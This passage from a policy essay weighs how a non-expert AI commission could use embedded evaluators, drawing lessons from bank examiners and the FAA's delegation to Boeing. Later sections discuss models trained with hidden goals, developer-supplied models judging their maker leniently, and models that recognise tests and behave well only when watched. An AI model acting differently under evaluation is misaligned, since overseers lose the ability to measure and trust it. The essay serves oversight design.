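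*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Apollo will need that right because it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

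OpenAI has given up some control over outside testers. In 2025, they needed its written approval before publishing, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It also offered to pay all of them, although some declined. But OpenAI still has a large say in what they investigate. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) describes four areas the company chose in September and its request for time to fix problems before assessors publish.

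### Resident examiners at banks

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors are public officials, and they have more power than METR because a bank cannot choose them, edit their findings or remove them, yet they have often been too timid.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what it had done wrong before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff and reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and so were less aggressive about finding problems and following up. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." He also found that employees were afraid to contradict their superiors.

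The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank "legal but shady." The examiners asked Goldman about the deal but did not stop it.

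Segarra had also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her over her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial, so no court decided who was right about the firing.

A lawyer could find the gap in Goldman's policies by asking for the documents. If Segarra's account is true, the difficulty came later, when her own agency had to act on her findings. An AI commission could reduce this risk by moving examiners between companies every year or two and by requiring supervisors to record their reasons for overruling an examiner. The drawback of frequent moves is that an examiner needs months to learn how a developer works.

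### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, but according to a 2019 *Seattle Times* investigation, many of the FAA engineers involved did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its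 pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what pilots must learn about the software.

The FAA had engineers who could have understood the change, so delegation can fail even when the regulator has experts. The Boeing employees who certified the company's designs also had to worry about their careers. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later published, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic and should find it easier to disagree with the company. But AI evaluators could repeat the FAA's mistake if they approve a model and the developer then changes it without telling them.

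### What a non-expert regulator could copy

The five lawyers could adopt features of the Gujarat trial by assigning evaluators to developers by lottery and paying them from a fee collected from every developer. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, a team of six costs $1.8 million, a small expense for a frontier developer. The lawyers could also make access a legal duty, so that no developer could withdraw it after a bad report, and require evaluators to send the commission an unredacted copy of each report.

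A lottery does less good when few evaluators are qualified. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has also helped the European AI Office and the British AI Security Institute. If only four organizations could examine a developer, but one sells it services and another is busy, the developer has an even chance of drawing whichever of the remaining two it prefers. The commission would also hesitate to ban a dishonest evaluator if that left only three.

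More money should bring in more evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture is also paid to help businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models. Its consultants might worry that a harsh report would lose them that business, even if evaluation fees came from a central pool.

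Repeating an evaluator's work is the hardest feature of the Gujarat system to copy. There, a second technician could measure the same chimney. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on reasonable choices about the analysis. Two honest teams could easily disagree, so the commission could not treat a different answer as proof that someone had lied.

It could instead test the evaluators on models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The lawyers could score such an exam with an answer key, but somebody independent of the evaluators and the developers would have to prepare the models. The exam would also measure skill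 rather than honesty, and dishonesty was the main problem with the Gujarat auditors.

### Using AI as the regulator's expert

A commission without engineers could also consult an AI model. The model could read an 8,000-page submission in a small fraction of the seven weeks an official would need, and flag contradictions with the developer's earlier reports. This would help a good deal against information capture by volume.

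The best models, however, come from the companies the commission would regulate. METR has already had to accept this kind of help, using the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyze data, so Anthropic's models seem to have helped analyze the evidence about Anthropic. METR's researchers could check the results, but the five lawyers could check much less. A developer might train its model to judge the company's safety record leniently, or the model might learn this from the company's documents without anyone intending it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer might also learn what the commission is investigating.

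The lawyers could put the same question to models from rival developers, but rivals may all benefit from the same weak rule. They could run an open-weight model on the government's own computers, which would keep their questions private but might give worse answers. In either case, they could ask for page references and read the pages themselves. They could also plant errors in a practice submission. If a model finds 15 of 20, they know that a report it finds no errors in could still have some. This test works for contradictions and missing documents, but it can't show whether a new safeguard will hold.

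### When a model can recognize a test

Even an expert and honest evaluator may get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing a finished model is not enough. Apollo also argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that much depends on the company's own procedures. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about models recognizing tests holds regardless of who makes it.

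Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 100 ordinary tasks. An evaluator who gives it 1,000 tasks should expect about ten failures and would almost certainly see at least one. But if the model recognizes 95 percent of the tests and always behaves well on those, only 50 tasks reveal its ordinary behavior, and the evaluator has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of seeing no failures. A customer who gives the same model a million ordinary tasks would see about 10,000.

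Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this weakens disclosure, a common legal remedy. If a company keeps a simple formula secret, a court can order the company to disclose it and an expert can check it. But if a system changes its behavior when someone evaluates it, Rost thinks even full access to its weights and training logs will not solve the problem. The argument rests on Rost's own ratings of six cases, and Rost accepts that the AI cases may look worse partly because their institutions are weaker. The exam with the hidden goal also suggests that access to weights and training data can help a great deal.

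Resident examiners have some advantage here because they can study records of ordinary work inside the company, where a model has less reason to behave as if someone were testing it. The five lawyers could require developers to keep those records. They could also require evaluators to estimate how often a model seemed to recognize a test, and could give a clean result less weight when that estimate was high.
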